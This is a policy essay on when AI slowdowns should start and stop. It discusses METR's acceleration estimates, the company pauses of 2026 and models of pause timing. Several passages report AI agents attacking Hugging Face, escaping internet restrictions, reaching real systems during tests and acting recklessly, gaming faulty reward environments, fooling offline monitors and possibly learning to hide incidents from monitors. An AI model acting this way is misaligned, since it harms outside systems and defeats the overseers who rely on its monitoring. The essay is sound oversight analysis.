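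The writer Ramez Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally show much shorter task lengths than METR's chart. He also argues that OpenAI's task length at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on the chart predicted. He uses little data from Anthropic, which hasn't released comparable detail, so his figures don't rule out faster progress there. But his explanation is convincing. Tests with automatic marking favour clear-cut tasks, and much of research isn't clear-cut. METR's own results on judgment support this. A task-length trigger would show that AI has become good at checkable software work, but a government would need other evidence before concluding that AI can run a research programme.

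### How far AI automates its own research

IFP argues that automating AI research is dangerous because it could make other risks arrive sooner, leaving less time to prepare defences, and because fewer people would oversee the research. A trigger could be based on how much of the research AI does or how much AI speeds it up.

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude, its family of models, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, but that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration of progress. The two findings are compatible. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and people took as long as before on the rest, research would take 74% of the time and go about 1.35 times as fast. Claude would have to do half the work to double the speed and two-thirds to triple it. This calculation leaves out any help Claude gives with work that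 people lead, so the share Claude leads is a poor guide to the speed-up.

METR's more recent estimate is higher. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with access to data on training, compute and unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that by October Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR is confident that faster growth in compute does not explain the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with much uncertainty.

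Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, concludes from the report that Anthropic seems to have crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy. This may be right, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgment. METR also warns that easily checked tasks may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the comparison period. Anthropic's own estimates on the same kind of index were at least 1.5 times and then 1.7 times. METR's figure of 1.9 is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models, so the rise doesn't show that research sped up further.

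Asking employees is easier but much less reliable. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that its latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, which METR treats as very weak evidence. Someone who works faster may still have to wait for an experiment to finish or for a colleague to decide. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in its February risk report, citing the sample size and question wording. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it. METR later estimated that this acceleration had happened, so a trigger set at full automation would have missed it.

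Even with better measurement, people would still disagree about what to do. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes significant disagreement about what results on AI research ability imply. In some economic models, automation would compress years of progress into months, while sceptics expect less acceleration.

### How much acceleration is too much

In Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), Tom Davidson proposes a threshold at which AI could triple the speed of a company's software progress compared with 2020–23. Software progress here means getting the same ability from less compute. A company that used to halve its compute requirements every 12 months would halve them every four, so after a year it would need an eighth of the compute for the same ability. Davidson compares this with going from GPT-3.5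 to GPT-4 in a year without extra training compute, though starting from far more capable AI. He thinks AI would probably have to automate more than 75% of research tasks to have this effect.

OpenAI's framework sets the threshold at a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months, or a fivefold speed-up. Google DeepMind used to give a twofold speed-up as an example, but according to the framework study, a later version only mentions "substantially accelerating from historical rates". METR's estimate of about a twofold speed-up would have been directly relevant to the old wording, but nobody outside the company can tell whether it is enough under the new one.

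The AI Futures Project chose a milestone instead of a multiple. Its milestone is the Automated Coder, defined as the point at which companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than stop using AI. This is hard to observe because no company is likely to face that choice. A company might also prefer AI to its engineers while the engineers were still doing valuable work. An inspector would have to rely on indirect evidence, such as how much work continues when engineers are absent.

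The group wants strict pacing at this point because it expects progress to become very fast and dangerous soon afterwards. In an example with deliberately rough numbers, AI developed at full speed takes a year and a half to go from the Automated Coder to outperforming top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and the chance of an irreversible AI takeover is 75%. Limits based on assessed risk lower that chance to about 40%. A reader who thinks these probabilities are much too high has less reason to start a slowdown at this point.

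Some of the group's members think starting now would be clearly good on balance, while others consider it neutral or only slightly good. They disagree partly because their median estimates for the arrival of the Automated Coder range from 2027 to 2030, and the sooner they expect it, the stronger the case for starting now. They also disagree about what an early start would gain or lose. But all of them want to try moderate pacing immediately so that governments and companies learn how to do it, and the group proposes strict measures once the Automated Coder arrives.

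IFP wants the government to specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that exceeded a threshold would have an incentive to move computing power and staff to making AI research safer, strengthening society's defences or spreading existing AI more widely. IFP's best argument is political. People disagree about a slowdown partly because they expect different amounts of acceleration, and a concrete threshold might let them compromise. But IFP hasn't proposed any numbers, and a sceptic would also want to know how often measurements might wrongly show that a company had exceeded a threshold.

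### Which triggers would have fired in 2026

The table applies several triggers to the evidence from 2026. The thresholds of 40 hours and of a quarter of AI research are invented for illustration. The others come from the companies and proposals above or follow directly from them.

| Trigger | Evidence from 2026 | Would it have fired? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's "Critical" cyber level | OpenAI announced in September that GPT-6 Astra had reached it | Yes |
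| Faster growth in Epoch's results | No recent speed-up as of August | No |
| 50% task length of 40 hours | METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol were 11.3, 71 and over 270 hours | Not if cheating counts as failure |
| AI leads a quarter of a company's AI research | Anthropic reported 26% for August | Yes |
| Progress twice as fast | Anthropic found no sustained doubling; METR later estimated about 2 times, with a range of 1.3 to 3 | Disputed |
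| Software progress three times as fast | METR's estimate covers all progress | Possibly |
| Progress five times as fast | Above METR's range for Anthropic | Not at Anthropic |
| Automated Coder | Anthropic's researchers use AI mainly as an assistant, according to Infobae | Probably not |

AI progress is closer to Davidson's threefold threshold than it looks. METR estimates how much faster models are improving overall, while Davidson counts only improvements from software. If half of the earlier progress came from growing compute, and that half hasn't sped up, software progress would have to triple for the total to double. The comparison is rough, because METR and Davidson use different base periods and nobody outside Anthropic can check the split between compute and software. But a government with this threshold would have had good reason to investigate in November.

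The triggers in the table give different results, even though several address the same fear. Results from public models gave no warning, while one company's internal data suggested a doubling of speed. This makes access to internal data more urgent than the exact choice of threshold. It also supports felipecalerof's view that no single trigger is best for detecting runaway software progress. He would combine measured productivity gains, the share of its compute that a company uses to run AI for its own research, and growth in an index such as Epoch's.

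### Whether a threshold comes too late

A common objection to capability triggers is that AI will already be too dangerous by the time anyone confirms that it has crossed the threshold. The AI Futures Project worries that, under its own proposal, AI could pass more dangerous milestones before people agree that the Automated Coder has arrived. It also worries that a government that promised to act at that point might change its mind.

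One reply is to leave a margin. Davidson would have companies pause at a twofold speed-up, unless they already have protective measures such as security that can keep out a state. A company would meet this test if it made three years' worth of software progress in 18 months and AI was plausibly the reason. The long period prevents a lucky few months from triggering a pause, but it also delays the warning. If progress suddenly became three times as fast, the company would not meet the test for nine months, during which it would make more than two years' worth of progress. Davidson allows a shorter test, one year's worth in six months, if AI is very likely the cause. The same jump would meet that test after three months.

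Since a margin works badly when acceleration is sudden, Davidson adds a leading indicator, a test that AI should pass well before it becomes dangerous. A company might argue, for example, that an AI unable to do five out of ten research tasks on its own couldn't greatly accelerate progress. Such a test is easier to design than one that measures the speed-up, because the only requirement is that a dangerous AI would be very unlikely to fail it. If an AI passes, the company pauses and lets a few employees try it in a controlled experiment. If the company then decides to continue, it reviews the decision every month for six months and sets a harder test.

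This would probably cause false alarms. IFP describes an experiment in which Anthropic's models improved results on an open problem in AI safety by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers in a similar amount of time. Such an AI might pass many tests of individual research tasks, yet METR's staff found no use for the evaluations that models designed. Davidson's approach limits the harm from a false alarm, since the company can resume once its experiment shows little effect. It works less well if the company also judges the experiment.

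A government could get more notice by starting when forecasters expect AI to reach a threshold within, say, a year, which would leave time to prepare inspectors and rules. But recent forecasts have been wrong in both directions. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. But Naam finds that forecasts greatly overestimated the length of real research tasks that AI can do. With errors this large, forecasts seem better suited to deciding when to prepare than when to impose strict limits.

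Limits could also take effect automatically when a measurement crosses its threshold, which would save the time officials need to decide. Felipecalerof suggests limiting how fast capabilities may grow, so that tests have time to catch a dangerous ability as it emerges. If a company may improve its models only slightly between rounds of tests, it can't go far past a threshold before someone notices. But the limit on growth has to be in place before a model crosses the threshold, so it amounts to a mild slowdown that starts without waiting for proof of danger.

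## Starting after an incident: the company pauses of 2026

Most of the pauses that AI companies announced in the summer and autumn of 2026 began because AI agents, models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves, had done things their developers had forbidden or thought impossible. The companies stopped some of their work while they made repairs. An incident can start a slowdown even if nobody has agreed on a threshold beforehand, but it leaves open what has to be true before work resumes. Researchers had already considered that question three years earlier.

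### The plan for coordinated pausing

Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed in 2023 that the developers of frontier models should all stop certain work whenever one of them discovers a sufficiently dangerous capability. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, and also stops developing and deploying similar models.
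3. The other developers learn of the failure and stop work on their own similar models.
4. The developer contains the model, investigates why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Developers resume only when they reach certain safety thresholds.

The last step is a stop condition. Alaga and Schuett suggest making it stricter than the start condition, so that a model has to pass harder and more varied tests than those it failed. Otherwise a developer could make a small change that brings the model just under the limit, resume, and soon have to stop again. They don't define either threshold, and they expect whoever decides will need some discretion.

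The four versions of the scheme differ mainly in who decides when a developer can resume. In the voluntary version, each developer decides for itself, and only public pressure holds it to the scheme. In the second, developers sign a contract and decide together, but this might violate antitrust law, and a developer could choose to pay the contractual fine and continue. In the third, one auditor tests every company's models, and nobody resumes without its permission. In the fourth, the law requires the tests and the pause, and a regulator decides when the pause ends. Alaga and Schuett find the common auditor particularly promising because it would work fairly well and companies might accept it. They would prefer any other version to the voluntary one, which most resembles what happened in 2026.

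Their trigger is a failed test, which ideally comes before any harm. In 2026 the agents had usually already reached systems they should have left alone, sometimes during the tests.

### OpenAI's summer halt

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR (2026) investigated and found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model still in development, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and it paused parts of its work on the model. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described the pause as perhaps the first public case of a leading company slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

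OpenAI gave more details on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks, the company had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release. This halt had ended by the time OpenAI announced it, but the largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold. This was a slowdown but not a full pause, since much other work continued under stricter controls. OpenAI acknowledged that the measure "did not halt all research".

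OpenAI gave both the attack and Astra's abilities as reasons. Altman added a third, telling the journalist Alex Heath, whom Mowshowitz quotes, that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". Having several reasons makes it harder to say when a slowdown should end. Better security might prevent another attack like the one in July, but it wouldn't fix the misalignment.

On 18 August OpenAI wanted to assess how models behaved in smaller runs, validate its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment before going ahead with the large run. It restarted the run ten days later. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), new safety and security requirements were in place by then. OpenAI did not say how much evidence of alignment it had wanted or whether it had found that much.

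It did publish some test results. In tests modelled on the July attack, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems 56% of the time when its usual safeguards were off, while Astra never did. This is encouraging, but the run was for future versions of Astra, which might behave differently after more training.

### The September halt

On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got round its internet restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot while trying to complete a search task. OpenAI stopped the run and then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with their use of tools. This was closer to a full pause than anything OpenAI had done in the summer.

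The incident almost certainly happened on 20 September, not 2 September as NDTV reports, probably because a zero was dropped. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) gives 20 September in its account of OpenAI's own report, as does TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, which also puts the start at 20 September. The 11 days seem to be counted from the incident. OpenAI decided on the wider halt only after stopping the first run, so the wider halt may have been slightly shorter.

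This time OpenAI stated a condition for resuming while the halt was still in force. It would wait until it had "validated that the gap is resolved and performed additional red-teaming" (attacks on its own systems to look for weaknesses). The condition requires the gap to be closed, but it only requires OpenAI to carry out the red-teaming, whatever the tests find.

The tests found previously unknown weaknesses that could have let agents out of their restricted environments, and OpenAI says it fixed them. It also said it had found no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors detecting it, though this doesn't rule out harder ways. OpenAI decided not to resume training the model involved in the incident.

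OpenAI resumed on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), so outsiders had little chance to question the decision. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had disclosed several vulnerabilities they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. OpenAI told them that it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

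The two halts to training lasted at most 25 days in total, about an eighth of the seven-month lead over China that Finke assumes. This may help explain why a company was willing to stop alone, even though many people in the industry think no company can sustain a long slowdown by itself. The new safeguards may set the company back more in the long run. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors. With a fixed amount of computing power, it can therefore run those models about 17% less while the monitoring continues.

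### Anthropic's suspensions

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained access to real computer systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. An outside partner's test environment had been connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company then paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its internal ones. It also suspended higher-risk environments for reinforcement learning, the simulated settings and tasks in which a model practises.

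Anthropic resumed the paused work in stages, with different conditions for different kinds of work. The external evaluations resumed after "several weeks", according to Reuters. Anthropic asked the organisations that run them to isolate the tests from the internet by default, tell the model what it may do and monitor it in real time. Most reinforcement learning had also resumed by 31 August, after Anthropic added a system to detect escape attempts. Some high-risk environments remained paused pending human review or a better version of the detector.

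Anthropic had already imposed a partial freeze in April, before it knew of these incidents. It was building training environments faster than it could check them, and more and more of them were faulty or let a model earn rewards by cheating. For about a month it allowed no changes to the environments in use while it rebuilt its checks. It flagged more than 10% of these environments and reinstated those only after repairs. The freeze began because a backlog had grown too large, which shows that a company can act on a warning sign before anyone is harmed.

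### Who decided, and what outsiders could confirm

The table compares the four halts.

| | OpenAI: two-week halt | OpenAI: largest run | OpenAI: September halt | Anthropic: suspensions after the July disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Hugging Face attack and early evidence about Astra's cyber abilities | The same | Agent reached the internet on 20 September | Models entered real systems during tests |
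| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | One large run, until 28 August | Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models, until 1 October | External cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments |
| What continued | Some other research, under stricter controls | Smaller training runs and tests | Work outside the announced halt, such as work on less capable models | Other training |
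| Stated condition for resuming | Safer research environments and wider monitoring | Validated safeguards and more evidence of alignment | Confirmation that the gap was closed, and more attack tests | New safeguards, with manual review of some environments |
| Who judged it met | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| What outsiders confirmed | METR confirmed the attack, but not the repairs | No outside check reported | No outside check of the repairs reported | METR agreed to investigate the incidents |

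None of these conditions has a numerical threshold, and each company decided for itself whether it could resume. OpenAI's September condition was the clearest, but nobody outside the company is known to have checked the repairs before training resumed.

The third step of Alaga and Schuett's scheme did happen informally. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic to search its own records, where it found its three incidents. The warning spread through publicity, without any agreement between the companies. But Anthropic suspended work because of what its own models had done, and no rule yet required one company to stop when another's model failed.

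In the next slowdown, Anthropic delayed pretraining from November to January and tied the delay to general progress on security and alignment rather than to the repair of a particular failure.

### Why incidents persuade people

An incident is easier to agree on than a measurement of progress. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had sped up by a factor of 1.3 to 3, and a sceptic can reasonably pick the lower end. It is much harder to deny that hundreds of agents attacked a real company, especially after an outside organisation has examined the records.

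Incidents also make it easier to argue for a slowdown. Anthropic observed that the summer's events had led to more discussion of pacing, and Altman told Heath that it was "a good time to slow down". Alaga and Schuett had already thought that a single incident might cause enough outcry to put significant pressure on developers, and that expectations can change faster than a contract or a law.

The harm an incident does is a poor guide to how much work should stop. The July attack affected another company's systems, while the September agent only sent questions to a chatbot, yet the September halt was broader. OpenAI explained that its safety case, the structured argument for why the training was acceptably safe, rested on the assumption that the model could not reach the live internet. The agent had shown that this assumption was false, so OpenAI could no longer rely on the argument for other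 training either.

This suggests that a failed safety assumption would be a better trigger than harm. A company could list the assumptions on which its safety depends and commit to stopping the affected work whenever one fails, even if no harm results. The failed assumption would also help determine how much should stop. If it concerns one partner's test environment, only tests there need to stop, whereas an assumption that underlies all training would require stopping all training. The rule would miss any danger that the list doesn't cover.

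### Harms that arrive late or without warning

An incident trigger works best if small failures come before large ones. To some extent they did in 2026, as Anthropic's earlier reports on its models had described milder forms of the behaviour behind its incidents. Other dangers may come without such warnings. If the first serious misuse of AI is the release of a dangerous virus, a pause afterwards comes too late for the victims. Many supporters of a slowdown are most afraid that AI will speed up its own development, but if it does so without doing anything forbidden, there may be no incident to trigger a pause.

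People may not notice an incident for months. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of its tests and found three incidents. It found a fourth only because it was assembling transcripts for METR in August and discovered that it had missed some. The fourth incident dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, so a start condition based on it would have taken effect about seven months late. Anthropic then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar or worse severity.

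An incident trigger depends on the system that finds incidents, and by 2026 that system was largely AI. Anthropic had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged, because there were too many for people to read. AI reviewers can be fooled. When Anthropic tried out new offline monitors that read a model's written reasoning, they missed the most serious incident because they accepted the model's argument that its environment was only a simulation. The company's new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably.

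How much harm a dangerous model causes also depends partly on luck. In one incident, an internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it detected that it was on the real internet. When Anthropic reran it from points in the same transcript, the model usually continued the attack. If only serious harm starts a slowdown, the timing of the slowdown therefore depends partly on luck.

### Incentives to hide incidents or not to look

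A company that pauses after every incident it finds has a reason to find fewer. Suppose two companies each have ten incidents a year and must pause for two weeks after each one they discover. One searches carefully and finds eight, while the other hardly looks and finds two. The careful company loses 16 weeks and the other loses four, although both are equally dangerous.

Alaga and Schuett recognised part of this problem. They expected developers to be reluctant to publish bad test results, and worried that developers might run tests in ways that kept their models below the danger threshold. They suggested protecting whistleblowers and giving a third party the right to see documents and interview staff. Anthropic's agreement with METR has some of these features, giving METR wide access to transcripts and allowing employees to share confidential information, initially for eight weeks. But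 Anthropic agreed voluntarily, and a company with more to hide could refuse.

A regulator could encourage companies to report incidents by requiring a one-week pause for an incident that a company reports itself and an eight-week pause for one that it hid. Hiding an incident would then save time on average only if the chance of discovery were below one in eight. The numbers are illustrative, and the rule works only for companies that know about their incidents. Because some companies may avoid looking, the regulator would also have to require regular searches and check that they are thorough.

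Models can learn to hide incidents too. If a company penalises a model in training whenever a monitor catches it, the model may learn to avoid the monitor instead of the forbidden behaviour. Anthropic modified the detector in its training environments for this reason. It also found that it had accidentally trained some models on their own written reasoning, which it tries to avoid because this might teach them to conceal what they are doing. Anthropic reports that Claude did not try to conceal evidence in its four incidents. If later models do conceal evidence, the number of known incidents could fall while the danger grows. That is also a problem for any plan to end a slowdown after a period without incidents.

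### Repairing the last failure

After an incident, the most natural stop condition is that the same thing can't happen again. Engineers can usually tell, often within weeks, whether they have fixed a particular fault, but the next failure may come from a different fault.

In the spring, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and set strict criteria that each team had to meet before returning to its normal work. Most teams had met them by early summer. The programme strengthened Anthropic's internal systems, but in July it emerged that models had escaped through an outside partner's test environment. Anthropic acknowledges that the programme had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties.

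OpenAI had a similar problem. In August it described new barriers between its research systems and the internet, and a rule that staff should pause the activity behind any of the most serious alerts unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. Yet on 20 September, 23 days after the large run restarted, an agent reached the internet. The training run didn't stop automatically as intended, and staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. If the 30-minute rule covered this alert, they took about five times as long as it allowed.

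New tests can also focus too closely on the last failure. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after the model misbehaved in ways that existing tests had not caught. OpenAI then built new tests from these failures. This makes sense, but passing those tests would show only that a later model avoids the known failures.

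A quick repair may also leave the underlying cause in place. Anthropic at first described its July incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that suited their task. It found no single root cause in their training. In a simulated version of the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so they might behave better in a real one. But a condition that required the cause to be understood and the behaviour to be rare would probably have kept more of Anthropic's work on hold for longer.

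Under that stricter condition, a company that had to explain every incident fully before resuming might never resume, because investigators may never find a single cause and researchers need to train and test models to learn whether a remedy works. The middle course is to require the repair and then a search for different failures, ideally by people outside the company. OpenAI's September condition partly met this standard, since its tests uncovered weaknesses other than the one the agent had used. To go further, OpenAI would have had to say in advance which findings would prolong the halt and let outsiders verify the repairs before 1 October.

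## How the starting point changes what a slowdown gains

The company halts of 2026 began when something went wrong, but people who write a start condition can choose when a slowdown begins. The choice matters because a month of delay gains more at some levels of AI capability than at others. A slowdown that starts too early may gain very little, and it can leave less time when people need it most.

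### The critical window

Felipecalerof uses the term "critical window" for the range of capability in which preparation helps most. It lies just below the level at which AI becomes seriously dangerous. In this window, alignment researchers can experiment on systems that closely resemble the dangerous ones, and they have capable AI to help them. With much weaker models, they have to guess which findings will still hold for later models.

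The best time for a slowdown can differ from one risk to another. For mass unemployment, it might be when AI starts to displace workers, because voters can then see the problem and governments find it easier to pass measures such as a basic income. This may happen years before or after the best time for alignment research, so one start date is unlikely to suit both.

The window has no clear boundaries, and people may not know when they are in it. It can also move. Once researchers have learned most of what they can from models at one capability level, more months at that level add little, and they need slightly stronger models to make progress. Felipecalerof therefore generally prefers moving slowly through the window over stopping at one point for a long time.

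A slowdown in the window also gives thieves more time to steal a dangerous model's weights, and gives more companies and countries time to match its abilities. If nobody uses the extra months to prepare, the slowdown could do more harm than good.

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows why the starting point matters. Capability starts at zero and rises by one point a month, and the critical window runs from 20 to 26 points. Without a slowdown, AI spends six months in the window. The table compares several slowdowns. In the rows with a catch-up, capability rises by 1.5 points a month after the halt until AI has recovered the stated share of the progress lost during the halt.

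| Slowdown | AI enters the window | AI leaves the window | Months in the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Month 20 | Month 26 | 6 |
| Six-month halt at 10, then normal speed | Month 26 | Month 32 | 6 |
| Six-month halt at 10, then full catch-up | Month 22.7 | Month 26.7 | 4 |
| Six-month halt at 10, then catch-up of half the lost ground | Month 23 | Month 29 | 6 |
| Six-month halt at 23, then normal speed | Month 20 | Month 32 | 12 |
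| Six-month halt at 23, then full catch-up | Month 20 | Month 31 | 11 |
| Half speed from 20 to 26 | Month 20 | Month 32 | 12 |

Halting early, at 10, and then resuming normal speed delays everything by six months but adds no time in the window. Going at half speed inside the window also delays AI's exit from it by six months, but doubles the time spent there. Anyone who judged the two policies only by how long they delay dangerous AI would rate them equal.

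The early halt does harm if AI catches up quickly afterwards. If AI advances 1.5 points a month after the halt, instead of the original one point, it takes a year to recover the six lost points. It passes through the whole window during that year, in four months instead of six.

The catch-up is fast because better chips and methods build up during the halt, so the same budget buys a much more capable model once training resumes. Investors may also put in more money because they expect a higher return from each training run.

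Full recovery is an extreme case. Felipecalerof expects progress to speed up after a pause but doesn't expect AI to return fully to its original path. If AI recovers half the lost ground, the burst ends at 19 points, just before the window, so the window lasts its usual six months. The distance to the window also matters. Even with full recovery, a halt at 2 points would do no harm in this example, because the burst would be over by the time AI reached 20.

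The example undervalues early slowdowns in one respect, because it assigns no value to time before the window. Governments can use that time to train inspectors and pass laws, and some of that work takes longer than six months.

### Why an overhang may shrink

A six-month pause would hardly affect the chip industry, so the overhang it left would probably be about six months of progress in chips and methods. Under a longer limit, companies may order fewer chips if they can't turn more computing power into better models. Chipmakers improve partly through experience and large production runs, so a long fall in demand would slow hardware progress, and the overhang would grow more slowly.

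The overhang also grows less if AI companies are still short of chips during the slowdown. This reason seems weaker. A rule that sends 70% of computing power to customers keeps the chips busy, but a company could switch many of them back to research on the day the rule ends.

Unlike a full pause, a slowdown that permits some progress uses up part of the overhang as it goes. Progress might also level off by itself, for instance because better methods become harder to find, and limits that lasted until then could end without a burst of progress. Felipecalerof is not confident about how the industry would respond, and the 2026 halts were too short to show it.

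A growing overhang can also undermine a slowdown before it ends. Suppose it costs $1 billion to build a model at the permitted limit, and the cost halves every year. After five years it costs about $31 million, so many more companies and countries can afford to break the limit, and they gain more by doing so. In *Pause For Thought*, a summary of a 2023 debate about pausing AI, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that if methods and chips keep improving, people will eventually be able to train dangerous AI on a laptop, and a ban would have to cover ordinary computers. A slowdown that starts years before the window may therefore be hardest to enforce when it becomes most useful.

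### When delay lowers the total risk

Whether extra time helps depends on two kinds of risk. State hazard is the risk per month spent at a given level of capability, such as the risk that someone uses an existing model to attack a power grid. Step hazard is the risk per unit of advance, such as the risk that the next model escapes its developers' control. A full pause stops further advances, but the state hazard continues.

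In the worked example, suppose each point of advance inside the window carries a 1% risk of catastrophe and each month there carries 0.2%. At normal speed, the six steps contribute 6% and the six months 1.2%, for a total of about 7.2%. At half speed, the time in the window doubles, so the state hazard contributes 2.4%. The total then depends on what people do with the extra six months:

- If preparation halves the step hazard, the total is 3% + 2.4% = 5.4%, so the delay helps.
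- If preparation reduces the step hazard by only a tenth, the total is 5.4% + 2.4% = 7.8%, so the delay does harm.

Delay breaks even if it cuts the risk from the steps by one fifth, because the extra months add 1.2 percentage points and the steps originally contributed 6. (Adding the risks slightly overstates the totals, but not enough to matter here.) In general, delay lowers the total risk if it reduces the risk from the steps by more than the state hazard multiplied by the extra months.

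An early halt adds less state hazard because weaker models can do less damage, but it probably does less to make later steps safer. If a burst of progress follows the halt, developers have less time to test each new model, and step hazard could rise.

State hazard also includes dangers unrelated to AI that a superintelligence might remove, such as engineered pandemics. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) argues that delay tends to lower total existential risk if the risk from AI is high compared with all other existential risks combined, and tends to raise it otherwise. War or an overhang could raise the risk from AI.

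Alexander puts the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20%. Without AI, he sees at least a 50% chance that humanity dies out or goes into severe decline within a century. If that danger were the same every year, a ten-year delay would carry a risk of about 7%, so it would improve humanity's chances only if it cut the risk from AI to below about 14%. A one-year delay would only have to cut it to below about 19.4%. Alexander expects the other dangers to take generations to become acute, so short delays should add even less risk than this. He thinks short, well-timed pauses could help a lot, although he fears a world that never gets advanced AI.

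According to *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021), it is best to delay launching a superintelligence as long as the chance of a safe launch grows proportionally faster than other dangers accumulate. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few per cent. People who care only about their own survival would accept a higher risk, which is a reason not to leave the timing to whoever reaches the threshold first.

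### Bostrom's case for a late pause

Bostrom makes the best-developed argument for waiting to slow down. He summarises his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and then pause briefly before deploying it fully.

His basic timing model weighs the risk of launching against the deaths that occur while people wait. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence, m₁ the death rate after a successful launch, and r the rate at which safety work reduces the risk that the launch kills everyone. It follows from the formula in Bostrom's appendix that people alive today gain most life expectancy if developers launch when this risk has fallen to

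(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

Bostrom sets m₀ at 1/40 and m₁ at 1/1,400. If safety work reduces the risk by 10% a year, r is about 0.105 and developers should launch when the risk falls to about 19%. They would wait only eight months if the risk started at 20%, and a little over nine years if it started at 50%. If safety work halves the risk each year, they should wait until it falls to about 3%, which takes 2.6 years from 20%. The longer wait is worthwhile because each year removes more of the risk. At a reduction of 90% a year, the wait from 20% drops to 1.3 years because the work is finished sooner.

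The case for a late pause depends on what Bostrom calls a safety windfall, which he adds to this model. Before AGI exists, researchers have to work on its predecessors. Once it exists, they can test the system itself and get its help, so safety improves very quickly at first and then more slowly as they run out of easier problems.

In one of Bostrom's scenarios, AGI arrives in five years, and safety work reduces the risk by 5% a year until then. The rate rises to 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after AGI arrives, then falls to 25% for one year, 5% for the next five years, and 2% after that. At these rates, safety work reduces the risk by about 30% in the first 0.3 years of AGI, but by only about 23% in the five years before it. A planner who can choose when to use a few months of slowdown should therefore use them right after AGI arrives.

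The best length for the pause depends on how dangerous AGI would be if developers launched it today:

| Risk if launched today | Best pause after AGI arrives |
|---|---|
| 1% | None |
| 5% | 3.6 months |
| 20% | 9.4 months |
| 50% | 1.3 years |
| 80% | 2.2 years |
| 99% | 5.7 years |

In the model, the planner can also shorten the years before AGI. If the risk is 20% or 50%, the best plan is to get AGI immediately and then pause for 1.3 years, which brings the launch forward by 3.7 years. At 80%, speeding up no longer helps. So even within the model, the advice to hurry depends on the risk estimate, and people disagree widely about that.

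In another version, the planner tests safety repeatedly and uses the results to decide when to launch. Compared with a pause of fixed length, testing lengthens the average wait in this scenario from 1.3 to 3.2 years and reduces the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In other scenarios it shortens the wait. Testing improves the outcome in all eight scenarios, but by less than 4% in each, partly because Bostrom assumes that the tests are infrequent and not very sensitive. This modestly supports ending a pause based on evidence rather than on a set date.

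Few people would accept a 19% chance of killing everyone, and Bostrom doesn't claim that they should. In a discussion of the paper, he wrote that, all things considered, he would not endorse its focus on people already alive, but thought it could be one part of a better view. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and finds that position abhorrent under present circumstances.

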